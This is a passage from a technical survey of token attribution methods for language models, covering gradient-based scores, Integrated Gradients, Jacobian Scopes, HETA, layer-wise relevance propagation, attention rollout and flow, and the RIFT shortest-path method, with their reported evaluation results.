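The second token has the larger estimated effect because the first token's two products nearly cancel. The norm of the products ignores their signs, so it doesn't reflect this cancellation. The signed sum is easier to interpret because it estimates the effect of a specific change to the input, which the norm of the products doesn't do. Rotating the axes of the embedding space also changes the norm of the products, but not the signed sum or the gradient norm.

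Integrated Gradients uses gradients from many inputs. It starts from a baseline input $x'$, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \cdot \int_0^1 g_i\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

At each point on the line, the metric changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x_i') \cdot g_i$. Integrating this rate from the baseline to the prompt gives $m(x) - m(x')$, so the scores of all positions sum to the difference in the metric between the two. Each Integrated Gradients score is a share of that difference, whereas the gradient norm measures only how sensitive the metric is to small changes around the real prompt. The scores must be signed for the sum to hold, so it fails if the analyst takes a norm at each position.

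### When the gradient is zero

The two clues from the previous section show why one might want shares of a difference. If either clue is enough for the right answer, the metric is $x + y - xy$ and its derivative with respect to $x$ is $1 - y$. When both clues are present, the derivatives with respect to $x$ and $y$ are both zero. The metric has saturated at its maximum, so changing either clue slightly has no effect.

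Integrated Gradients starts from a prompt with neither clue and averages the derivative as the strength $\alpha$ of both clues rises from 0 to 1. The derivative at each point is $1 - \alpha$, so the average is one half.

| | Either clue suffices | Both necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, each clue | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, each clue | ½ | ½ |

The first row matches the leave-one-out scores and the second matches the Shapley values. Integrated Gradients therefore avoids the false zeros but, like Shapley values, can't distinguish redundant clues from cooperating ones.

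A program can evaluate the gradient only at a sample of points on the line. With the 20 evenly spaced points that Liu and colleagues use, from 0.05 to 1, each redundant clue gets 0.475 and the total is 0.95 instead of 1. Real models are much less smooth than this example, which helps explain why Nguyen's attributions were so far from their expected total even with ten times as many steps.

An important token can also have a tiny gradient. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, with a logit difference of 7 in favour of the right one, and a single token supplies all 7. Removing that token would lower the log-probability of the right answer by 0.69, but gradient times input estimates a fall of 0.006, because log-probability is almost flat when an answer is nearly certain. If the metric is the logit difference, the same calculation gives the correct fall of 7. The ranking of tokens within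 this prompt is the same with either metric, but log-probability makes scores from confident and uncertain predictions hard to compare.

### The missing baseline

Integrated Gradients first became popular for images, where a black picture is a reasonable baseline that contains no information. Text has no equivalent, because no ordinary token stands for the absence of information. Researchers often use the zero vector as the baseline, but it is usually not the embedding of any token.

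A real token gives a clearer comparison, but it can make Integrated Gradients unnecessary. If the record is "river: M" and the baseline is "river: K", the two prompts differ at only one position. Every other position has $x_i - x_i' = 0$ and scores zero, so the changed position gets the whole difference, which two ordinary forward passes would also give. Integrated Gradients is useful only when the baseline changes several positions, and the intermediate points are then mixtures of embeddings that did not occur in training.

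Liu and colleagues found that a zero baseline can distort Integrated Gradients. They used Llama-3.2 1B to predict a person's politics from a short description, and the gradient norm showed that "liberal" was most sensitive to the token "Columbia". Integrated Gradients instead gave large scores to the earliest tokens. The gradients near the zero end of the line were large enough to dominate the average, and they were concentrated on those first positions. Liu and colleagues attribute this concentration to attention sinks. Further along the line, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

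Normalisation probably explains much of their size. Each layer of a Llama model rescales its input to a standard length before attention, so when an embedding is very short, a small change of fixed size can greatly alter what the first attention block receives. The change must alter the embedding's direction to have this effect, because rescaling removes changes along the embedding itself. In a signed sum, the large products would therefore tend to cancel. Liu and colleagues take the norm at each position, which prevents this cancellation, so their results may make Integrated Gradients look worse than signed scores would.

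### Jacobian Scopes

The gradient of one logit is a special case of something more general. Let $y$ be the normalised vector at the final position, just before the unembedding matrix, and let $J_t = \partial y / \partial x_t$ be the Jacobian at source position $t$. This matrix describes how a small change in the embedding at $t$ changes each dimension of $y$. Computing all of it takes one backward pass per dimension. Liu and colleagues instead choose a single direction $v$ in the output space and define the score as

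$$\text{Influence}_t = \|v^{\top} J_t\|_2,$$

which is the largest movement of $y$ along $v$ that a small change at $t$ can cause, per unit of change. One backward pass from the number $v^\top y$, with $v$ held fixed, gives this for every position. The choice of $v$ determines what the scores explain, and Liu and colleagues offer three.

Semantic Scope sets $v$ to the unembedding vector of a target token, so $v^\top y$ is that token's logit and the score is the norm of the logit's gradient. In the paper's examples, the logit of "truthful" is most sensitive to "deceive" in the instructions, and the logit of "nice" is most sensitive to "argue". Because the score is a norm, it doesn't indicate whether "deceive" raised or lowered the logit.

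Fisher Scope covers the whole output distribution, which is harder because the obvious score, the first-order change, is always zero. We can measure the change in the distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_v p_v \log(p_v / p'_v)$. For small changes, each term is about minus the change in $p_v$. Probabilities always sum to 1, so these changes sum to zero and the first-order terms cancel. We can also see this from the fact that the divergence is zero when nothing changes and positive otherwise, so the real prompt is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero.

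The first effect that remains is quadratic. If two tokens each have probability ½ and a change shifts their logit difference by 0.1, the divergence is about 0.00125. A shift of 0.2 gives 0.005, four times as much. In general, for a small change $\delta$ in the embedding at $t$,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top J_t^\top F J_t\, \delta, \qquad F = W^\top\bigl(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\bigr)W,$$

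where $W$ is the unembedding matrix with one row per token and $p$ is the vector of output probabilities. Second-order effects are usually expensive to compute because they involve the second derivatives of the network. Here those second derivatives are multiplied by the slope of the divergence, which is zero, so they drop out and the Jacobian is enough.

The matrix $F$ describes how much the distribution changes when $y$ moves in each direction. Fisher Scope takes $v$ to be the top eigenvector of $F$, the direction in which a small movement changes the distribution most. On Llama-3.2 1B, this direction accounted for about 37% of the total on average, and the top ten for about 65%. Using up to 256 directions improved the scores only slightly and required one backward pass per direction.

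Working out $F$ for a model that hesitates between just two tokens makes its meaning clearer. It reduces to

$$F = p_1 p_2\,(w_1 - w_2)(w_1 - w_2)^\top,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two unembedding vectors. The top eigenvector points along $w_1 - w_2$, so Fisher Scope ranks positions by the gradient norm of the logit difference between the two candidates. It needs no target from the analyst because the probabilities select the contrast.

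Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$, $v = y / \|y\|$. Lengthening $y$ without changing its direction multiplies every logit by the same factor, which sharpens the distribution as lowering the sampling temperature would. The score measures how strongly each position can affect the length of $y$. Liu and colleagues recommend it for predicting sequences of numbers, because the model spreads its probability over perhaps 20 neighbouring values and no single value is a sensible target. When Llama-3.2 continued a chaotic series from a weather model, the highest scores fell on earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. On random walks, which have no recurring pattern to copy, the scores were mostly higher for recent values.

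But a model can also become more certain because $y$ turns towards one token's unembedding vector, and Temperature Scope accounts only for the length of $y$, holding its direction fixed. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models rescale the final vector to a standard length and then multiply each dimension by a learned constant, so the length of $y$ varies only because those constants differ. Temperature Scope may therefore miss a large share of the changes in confidence.

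### How well the Scopes predict the effect of removal

Liu and colleagues compared the three Scopes with gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on six models, using 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA consists of story passages whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context. IWSLT2017 has German sentences from TED talks with English translations, and the model predicts the last word of the translation. For each passage, they replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and recorded the fall in the log-probability of the correct word. Their summary measure, AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), combines the three falls, and a larger fall counts as a better ranking.

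The table gives the average advantage of the best Scope over the best of the two older methods in each setting.

| Model | LAMBADA | IWSLT2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.036 | 0.049 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.055 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.141 | 0.025 (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.162 | 0.081 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.109 | 0.037 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.110 | −0.145 |

The best Scope won significantly in 10 of the 12 settings and lost one, to Integrated Gradients on Gemma-3 4B. Most margins are small. On LAMBADA with Llama-3.2 1B, the best Scope scored 1.32, gradient times input 1.28 and a random ranking 0.26. The comparison also slightly favours the Scopes, because it picks the best of three Scopes and the best of two other methods using the same passages. Fisher Scope alone is a fairer test, and it still averaged higher than gradient times input in all 12 settings.

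Temperature Scope's one loss to Integrated Gradients may depend on what replaces the removed tokens. When Liu and colleagues used a padding token instead of a zero vector, Temperature Scope came out ahead on Gemma-3 4B translations, scoring 0.48 to Integrated Gradients' 0.42. The zero-vector test could have helped Integrated Gradients, whose baseline also replaces tokens with zero vectors.

Fisher and Temperature Scope don't use the correct word, yet they matched or beat the methods that do in most settings. Liu and colleagues suggest that the likely predictions depend most on the tokens that move the whole distribution. The two-token case suggests another reason. The methods that use a target all explained its raw logit, which includes effects that raise every logit equally, while Fisher Scope uses something close to a logit difference. A gradient norm for the logit difference or the log-probability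 might therefore do as well, but the experiment didn't include one. AOPC also rewards any removal that damages the prediction, so using the target gives a method little advantage.

### Adding second derivatives

If the gradient can vanish at an important token, the next derivative might still detect it. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, build a score partly on this idea. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the embeddings change. HETA combines it with two other quantities:

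$$s_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

$M_i$ multiplies attention weights across layers, counts only routes that end at the final position, and accounts for the size of the value vectors. The $M_i$ values sum to 1 over the prompt. $S_i$ measures the size of the second derivatives of the answer's log-probability at token $i$. $I_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output distributions with and without token $i$. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5.

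The last quantity is a leave-one-out score, so HETA needs a masked forward pass for every token as well as extra backward calculations for the Hessian. Pramanik and colleagues report 455 seconds for 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using one A100 graphics card. That time looks too short. A forward pass over 512 tokens takes about 6 trillion operations, so masking each token in turn would take at least 5 seconds per prompt at the card's top speed, even if the program reused the states of the tokens before each masked one. The 1,000 prompts would then take over 5,000 seconds, and computing second derivatives would add to that.

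HETA's reported accuracy is high, but its advantage over other methods varies greatly between measures. On GPT-J and a dataset of long-distance word associations, HETA scored 10.3 on Soft-NC, which is based on how the output shifts when the input is perturbed according to the attribution scores. The best of nine other methods scored 2.05. When Pramanik and colleagues deleted tokens in order of importance on the same model and dataset, HETA scored 0.60, GiLOT 0.59 and Integrated Gradients 0.52.

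Another test uses 2,000 prompts, each made by joining a passage of fiction to a science passage that answers a question. Each method's score is the share of its attribution on the relevant science tokens minus the share on the fiction. The shares sum to at most 1, so the score can't exceed 1. But the reported values for HETA are between 4.25 and 5.10, and several other methods also score above 1, so the published numbers can't be the quantity defined in the text.

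The second-order term has weak theoretical support. To show how gradients fail, Pramanik and colleagues use the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, which is zero unless the inputs sum to more than 2. At $(0, 0)$ the gradient is zero, although raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would change the output. But the function is flat around that point, so its second derivatives are zero too. They also mention a smooth version, $\log(1 + e^z)$. Its second derivative, $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$, is always smaller than its first, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. At $z = -10$ both are about 0.00005.

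The two redundant clues are a better case for second derivatives, since the mixed derivative of $x + y - xy$ with respect to $x$ and $y$ is −1. HETA's main formula would still give both clues a score of zero. It estimates $S_i$ by changing the embedding of token $i$ and measuring how the gradient at that same token changes, which leaves out the mixed derivatives between tokens. The remaining second derivatives are zero here, and masking one clue has no effect either. An appendix defines $S_i$ with the mixed derivatives included, which would give each clue a positive value, but it takes absolute values and so would treat redundant and cooperating clues alike.

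The experiments suggest that the Hessian helps, but less than the other parts. Pramanik and colleagues removed one part at a time and measured how well the top-scoring tokens matched the evidence for the answer, averaging over four models. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.81 to 0.72 without the Hessian, to 0.69 without the masking term and to 0.64 without the attention term. In the most relevant comparison, they replaced the Hessian with squared gradients, which take much less compute to calculate. This lowered the deletion score on GPT-J from 0.61 to 0.52, so the second derivatives provided information that the first derivatives lacked. Given the problems with the other reported numbers, an independent replication would be valuable.

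### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also uses a single backward pass but calculates a different quantity, called "relevance". *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) explains that LRP was designed to find which pixels an image classifier relied on. The method starts with the answer's logit as the total relevance and divides it among the units of the layer below. It then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and so on down to the embeddings. The total should stay the same at every layer, a property known as conservation. Summing the relevance over an embedding's dimensions gives that position a signed score.

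When a unit adds up its inputs, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a total of 4, and the unit has relevance 2, the inputs get 3 and −1. This becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With 6 and −5.9, the total is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 becomes 60 and −59. Most versions add a small number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator to prevent this, but relevance is then only approximately conserved.

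*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the usual rule for an activation function, which turns one number into another. The input receives all of the output's relevance. This rule handles saturation in a single unit. At $z = 5$, for example, $\tanh(z)$ is 0.9999 but almost flat, with a slope of 0.00018. Gradient times input therefore gives the input a score of 0.0009, while LRP gives it 0.9999, as if the function were a straight line through the origin.

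Each of these rules amounts to a different slope for one operation, so a program can run an ordinary backward pass with some of the slopes replaced. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the result as

$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x m,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies dimension by dimension and $\widetilde{\nabla}$ is the modified gradient. LRP is therefore gradient times input with different derivatives, at about the same cost.

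LRP needs more rules for transformers because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, such as attention weights and values. For a product $ab$, gradient times input assigns $ab$ to each factor, so the two shares sum to twice the product. AttnLRP, the attention-aware version from 2024, restores conservation by assigning half of the product to each factor. It also passes relevance back through the softmax to the queries and keys, so a token can receive credit for directing attention as well as for supplying content. Some earlier implementations applied LRP rules only within attention, and *A Close Look* notes that they did not redistribute relevance through the MLP blocks.

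Unlike a gradient, an LRP score can depend on how the model computes a function. The metric for the redundant clues, $x + y - xy$, equals $1 - (1 - x)(1 - y)$. With the first formula, each clue gets 1 from the sum and loses ½ through the product, which leaves ½. With the second, the product is zero when both clues are present and the constant 1 gets all the relevance, so both clues score zero. Integrated Gradients gives each clue ½ in either case. Conservation ensures that the scores have the right total, but not that they are divided correctly. The scores can also differ from the effect of removing a token, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines this difference.

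### The relevance of position

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods for transformers assigned no relevance to the information a model receives about token positions.

The loss is easiest to see in models that add a position vector $P_i$ to the token embedding $E_i$. The first layer receives $z_i = E_i + P_i$, and the backward pass assigns relevance to this sum. If $E_i$ is 0.3 and $P_i$ is 0.7 in some dimension, then the token is responsible for only 30% of the relevance there. A method that reports just the token's part loses the other 70%, and the scores no longer add up to the logit. The repair is to apply the rule for sums to the position vector as well:

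$$R(P_i) = P_i\, \frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}.$$

Rotary encoding has no position vector to receive relevance. Instead, each layer rotates the query and key at position $i$ by angles that depend on $i$. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as an extra input to each layer. AttnLRP already assigns relevance to the rotated queries and keys, so they apply its rule for products and pass half of that relevance to the rotation:

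$$R(\text{rotation}_i) = \tfrac12 R(\text{query}_i) + \tfrac12 R(\text{key}_i).$$

The paper proves that these rules conserve relevance. The final score for position $i$ adds its positional relevance from every layer to the relevance of its embedding, but includes only the positive amounts. The published scores therefore don't sum to the logit, even though the underlying relevance does, and they can't identify a token that counts against the answer. An analyst who needs signed scores could keep the negative amounts.

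Bakish and colleagues report that the repaired method significantly outperformed AttnLRP in tests that removed parts of the input in order of relevance, both on fine-tuned text classifiers and on Llama 3 without fine-tuning. They also report gains on image models. In some cases, positional relevance alone did better than the best existing methods, even though those methods had discarded it.

However, a higher combined score doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself mattered more. If a model attends to the first token of a prompt because it comes first, the repaired method gives that position credit it would still get if the token were different. To show which words influenced an answer, it is better to report the two parts separately, since the method already computes each one before adding them.

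## Reading influence from attention weights

At the final position, each attention head assigns a positive weight to every earlier position. Averaging these weights over heads gives one score per source position. The forward pass already computes the weights, so this method needs no backward pass or altered prompts. But a weight measures only how much a head reads from a position, not what information it reads or how later layers use that information. In the four-position example, position 1 received 40% of the attention and contributed nothing.

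### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the common assumption that attention weights identify the words responsible for a prediction. Most of their models used a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, followed by a single attention layer that averages the resulting states.

One study compared attention weights with leave-one-out scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 if they are unrelated. The average τ was between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the dataset and class. On almost every dataset, leave-one-out scores and gradients agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

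Jain and Wallace then held the states fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights among the words often barely altered the output, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output nearly the same. On one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but weights concentrated on "was" gave the same prediction.

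The four-position example shows why such alternatives exist. Weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 on the values 0, 5, 1 and 0 give a total of 2.1, and so do weights of 0, 0.42, 0 and 0.58. The later computation receives only this total, which many sets of weights can produce.

In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its weights from the states it averages. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests of their own:

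- They forced all the weights to be equal. On news topics the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention did almost nothing there and the dataset couldn't settle the question. On diabetes diagnoses from hospital records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the model with eight random seeds to see how much the weights vary anyway. For one of the two diabetes classes they varied a lot, which makes the alternative weights found there less surprising.
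- They trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending differently. This worked, but the weights moved less far than Jain and Wallace's had.
- They gave fixed weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently.

So trained attention weights contain information about which words are useful, but a model can make the same predictions with other weights. For position scores, the more important result is that attention weights agree weakly with leave-one-out scores, and Wiegreffe and Pinter found this result convincing.

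How well attention weights agree with other measures of a word's influence depends on what the states contain. Jain and Wallace found that the average correlation between attention and gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47 for recurrent models, and between 0.48 and 0.84 for a simple model in which each state depends on one word. In a transformer, every attention layer mixes the states further. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. Attention in the first layer had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the effect of blanking out each word, but in the five later layers the correlation was between −0.11 and 0.29.

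In a newer example, from *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), the prompt tells a language model not to use a particular word. In the conditions where most failures occurred, average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These averages don't show whether the instruction worked, but they cover all heads, so a few heads may have behaved differently.

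### What a head takes from each position

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, multiply the attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to:

$$\|a_{i,j}\, f(x_j)\|_2, \qquad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V)\, W_O.$$

BERT reads text in both directions and adds separator tokens between passages. These separators receive very large attention weights, but their vectors are short where the weights are large. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Multiplying each weight by the vector's length therefore removes most of the separators' apparent importance but changes the ranking of ordinary words less systematically.

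A vector's length does not indicate its direction. Suppose three positions add the vectors (0, 5), (0, −5) and (2, 0) to a state. The vectors have lengths 5, 5 and 2, but the first two cancel, so the sum is just the third vector, (2, 0).

ALTI, a method from Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, takes direction into account by measuring how close each vector is to the sum. Let $y_i$ be the output of an attention block at position $i$, including the residual connection and normalisation, and let $T_{i,j}$ be the part that comes from position $j$. The contribution is

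$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{i,j}\|_1\bigr)}{\sum_k \max\bigl(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{i,k}\|_1\bigr)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values. In the example above, the first two vectors are each at a distance of 7 from the sum, whose own size is 2, so they score zero and the third position gets all the credit. The formula also gives zero to a vector that points away from the output, so it can't show that a position worked against the result.

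Value zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), sets the value vector at one position to zero, leaves the attention weights alone, and measures how much the states at other positions change. In the four-position example, zeroing the value at position 2 lowers the output by exactly that position's contribution, 2.0, because softmax doesn't redistribute the attention as it does under blocking. Value zeroing did better than earlier methods in three kinds of evaluation, all on models that read in both directions.

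None of these measures depends on which answer the analyst wants to explain. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, bring in the answer by applying Integrated Gradients to the attention weights of a layer instead of to the embeddings. For head $h$ with attention matrix $A_h$,

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha,$$

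where $A$ contains the attention matrices of all heads in the layer and $F$ is the metric. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, every weight grows from zero to its real value. If the metric is linear in the head's output, as in the four-position example, each score is the weight times the value, so the method again returns the contribution. In earlier layers the gradient also accounts for what the rest of the network does with the information. The intermediate weights don't sum to one, however, so the model processes states that it never meets in normal use.

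When Hao and colleagues kept only the 10% of BERT's heads that their method scored highest, accuracy on a test of logical inference between sentences was about 60%. It was about 40% when they chose the heads with a simpler gradient formula. This supports the method's ranking of heads, but it doesn't test scores for individual tokens. The method scores connections between two positions in one layer, so scoring input tokens requires a way to combine the layers.

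### Rollout and flow

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, combines the layers by multiplying their attention matrices. Let $\bar A^l$ be the attention matrix of layer $l$ averaged over heads. The residual connection carries each state forward unchanged, so they add the identity matrix $I$ and divide by two to make each row sum to one again:

$$\hat A^l = \tfrac12 \bar A^l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^L \hat A^{L-1} \cdots \hat A^1.$$

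The entry of $R$ in row $t$ and column $s$ is the score of source position $s$ for final position $t$. It equals the sum, over every route from $s$ to $t$, of the product of the weights along that route.

Attention flow uses the same graph but treats the weight on each connection as its capacity. The score of $s$ is the most that can flow from $s$ at the input to $t$ at the last layer, when no connection carries more than its capacity and everything that enters an intermediate node also leaves it. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) formalizes this as a maximum-flow problem. A route with weights 0.5 and 0.2 adds 0.1 to rollout but could carry a flow of 0.2 on its own. Routes that share a connection also share its capacity, so their flows can't simply be added.

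On the verb task, rollout and flow agreed with the blanking test much better than raw attention did, with last-layer rank correlations of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.29 respectively. The advantage nearly vanished on DistilBERT, a small pretrained model tested on film-review sentences, where the correlations with gradients were 0.13, 0.14 and 0.09. However, gradients are a less direct standard than blanking out words.

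Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally in every layer. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) compared the length of the vector a position receives from other positions with the length of the vector it keeps from itself. The share from other positions was well below one half, so rollout overstates how much the layers mix information between positions in the models tested.

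ALTI replaces $\hat A^l$ with its own contribution matrices and multiplies them the same way. On BERT and two related models, its rankings did better in removal tests than those from gradient methods on all four datasets, especially with long reviews. However, the comparison did not include signed gradient scores, since all the gradient scores were norms or averages of absolute values.

*Information Flow Routes* (2024) keeps only the most important connections for a prediction instead of multiplying all of them together. *The Same But Different* (2024) describes the method as computing how much each head contributes to the residual stream, then building a graph of which states supplied information to which others. The method needs one forward pass and no matched prompts, but it tends to find larger and more generic sets of components than patching does. Like rollout and flow, it ignores the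 target token.

### Why early tokens get high scores

Abnar and Zuidema removed the causal mask from their model and warned that both methods would favour the first tokens if a mask were used. Later studies measured the size of this effect in decoders, the left-to-right models that generate text.

One cause is the number of routes. In each layer, information can stay at its position or move to a later one. A route from $s$ to $t$ divides a distance of $t - s$ among $L$ layers, which is possible in

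$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

ways. With three layers, a token one position back has 3 routes, since the single step can happen in any layer, and a token ten positions back has 66. With 28 layers, the numbers are 28 routes from one position back and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a hundred back. If every connection had the same weight, rollout would be proportional to this count. Jin and colleagues prove that flow would grow in proportion to $t - s + 1$, the number of positions from the source to the end.

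Real attention weights are unequal and must sum to one, but the preference for early tokens remains. Rollout is equivalent to a random walk that starts at the final position in the last layer. At each layer, the walk stays put with probability one half and otherwise jumps to a position chosen according to the attention weights. A token's score is the probability that the walk ends at that token. The causal mask prevents the walk from ever moving to a later position.

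Suppose every position spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions. Each layer then moves the walk, on average, a quarter of the remaining distance to the start of the prompt. After 28 layers, a walk that began 300 positions from the start is on average 0.1 positions from it, so the first token gets nearly all the credit. This result depends heavily on the assumption about the residual connection. If the walk stayed put 80% of the time at each layer instead of 50%, the average distance would be 16 positions.

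Jin and colleagues saw this drift when they applied rollout to only the first few layers of two 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. With two layers, the rank correlation between a token's score and its closeness to the answer was 0.59, so recent tokens tended to score higher. With all 28 layers, the correlation was −0.66.

For flow, the last layer alone can fix the ranking. Whatever leaves position $s$ must enter the final position from $s$ or from somewhere after it, so the flow can't exceed

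$$\sum_{j=s}^{t} \hat A^L_{t,j}.$$

This sum can only increase as $s$ moves earlier. In the four-position example, if we halve the weights and give the other half to the final position's own state, the limits for positions 1 to 4 are 1.00, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55. Position 1 has the highest limit although it contributes nothing. In one Qwen3 model, the flow exactly equaled this limit.

Across the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tested tokens from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts, so the ranking gave no information beyond token order. In Llama 3.2, its correlation with closeness to the answer was between −0.67 and −0.55. The measured effects of replacing tokens hardly depended on position, so the real preference that models can have for some positions doesn't explain these results.

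### The path of least resistance

Jin and colleagues' alternative, RIFT (Resistance-based Information Flow in Transformers), scores each token by its single best route. They treat the attention graph as an electrical circuit. The connection from position $j$ to position $i$ in layer $l$ has conductance

$$c_l(i,j) = \tfrac12\bigl(\bar A^l_{i,j} + \delta_{i,j}\bigr),$$

where $\delta_{i,j}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. These are the same numbers that rollout uses. The resistance of a connection is $1/c_l(i,j)$, and the resistance of a route is the sum over its connections. The score is

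$$\mathrm{RIFT}(s) = \frac{1}{\min_P \sum_{l=1}^{L} 1/c_l(j_l, j_{l-1})},$$

where $P$ ranges over all routes $s = j_0 \le j_1 \le \cdots \le j_L = t$. If every connection had the same conductance, every route would have the same resistance, so all tokens would score the same however many routes they had.

Checking $10^{27}$ routes one at a time is impossible, but a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the best one quickly. Let $B_l(i)$ be the lowest resistance from position $i$ after layer $l$ to the final position after the last layer. At the top, $B_L(t) = 0$ and every other value is infinite. The algorithm then works down one layer at a time:

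$$B_{l-1}(j) = \min_{i \ge j} \left[\frac{1}{c_l(i,j)} + B_l(i)\right].$$

This works because the best route from a node must continue along the best route from the next node. After the last step, the score of each source position $s$ is $1/B_0(s)$. The number of operations is proportional to $LT^2$ for a prompt of $T$ tokens. On Wikipedia paragraphs, the search took a median of 1.3 milliseconds on one processor thread. Attention flow took about 73 seconds per prompt with the solver Jin and colleagues used, longer than it takes to replace every token and rerun the model.

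Staying at the same position has a resistance between 1 and 2 per layer. Moving to another position has a resistance of 2 divided by the attention weight, so a single jump with a low weight can account for most of a route's total resistance. Suppose a token can reach the answer through either one jump with an attention weight of 0.02 or two jumps with weights of 0.2 each. The single jump has a resistance of 100, while the two jumps have a total of 20. Rollout instead multiplies the jumps' conductances (the inverse of resistance), which would give 0.01 for both routes.

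### How well RIFT predicts replacement effects

The tests used three Qwen3 models, two with 1.7 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. Besides the one-hop and two-hop records described earlier, Jin and colleagues wrote prompts in which each key appears twice, with a different letter each time, and the model has to give the letter that came first. They also used questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a single word in the paragraph.

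The test covered 12 source tokens in each prompt, including the relevant ones. The scores had to predict the absolute effect of replacing each token, averaged over two replacements. The metric was the logit difference for records and the answer's log-probability for Wikipedia questions.

RIFT was developed on separate prompts after the original idea, effective resistance, had failed. Effective resistance lets current spread over all routes and, like flow, mostly reflects position. The analysis was then fixed before it was tested on 576 new prompts in nine groups of 64. The table shows the average rank correlation with replacement effects, where "distance" simply scores closer tokens higher.

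| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Distance | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop records | 283 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Two-hop records | 34 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

RIFT beat all three baselines in each of the nine groups, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.68. Distance did well on two-hop records only because the relevant records came near the end of those prompts.

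The effects of two random replacements of the same token agreed only at 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT's 0.52 to 0.68 isn't directly comparable with these figures, because it was measured against the average of the two replacements, which is less noisy. Against a single replacement, RIFT scored 0.48 to 0.63, or 77% to 96% of the agreement between the two. By a rough estimate, a perfect method could reach 0.86 to 0.91 against the averaged effects, which leaves room for improvement.

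Much of RIFT's success comes from finding the relevant record. On the synthetic tasks, marking only the tokens of that record as important gave correlations of 0.65 to 0.70, better than RIFT's 0.52 to 0.63. Finding the record is still useful, because an analyst with a real prompt usually doesn't know which passage is relevant. But among tokens outside that record, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, partly because their effects are small and noisy. RIFT did better on the Wikipedia paragraphs, where it ranked the answer word first in 115 of 128 prompts. Among words that were neither the answer nor part of the question, its correlations were 0.44 and 0.42 for the two models.

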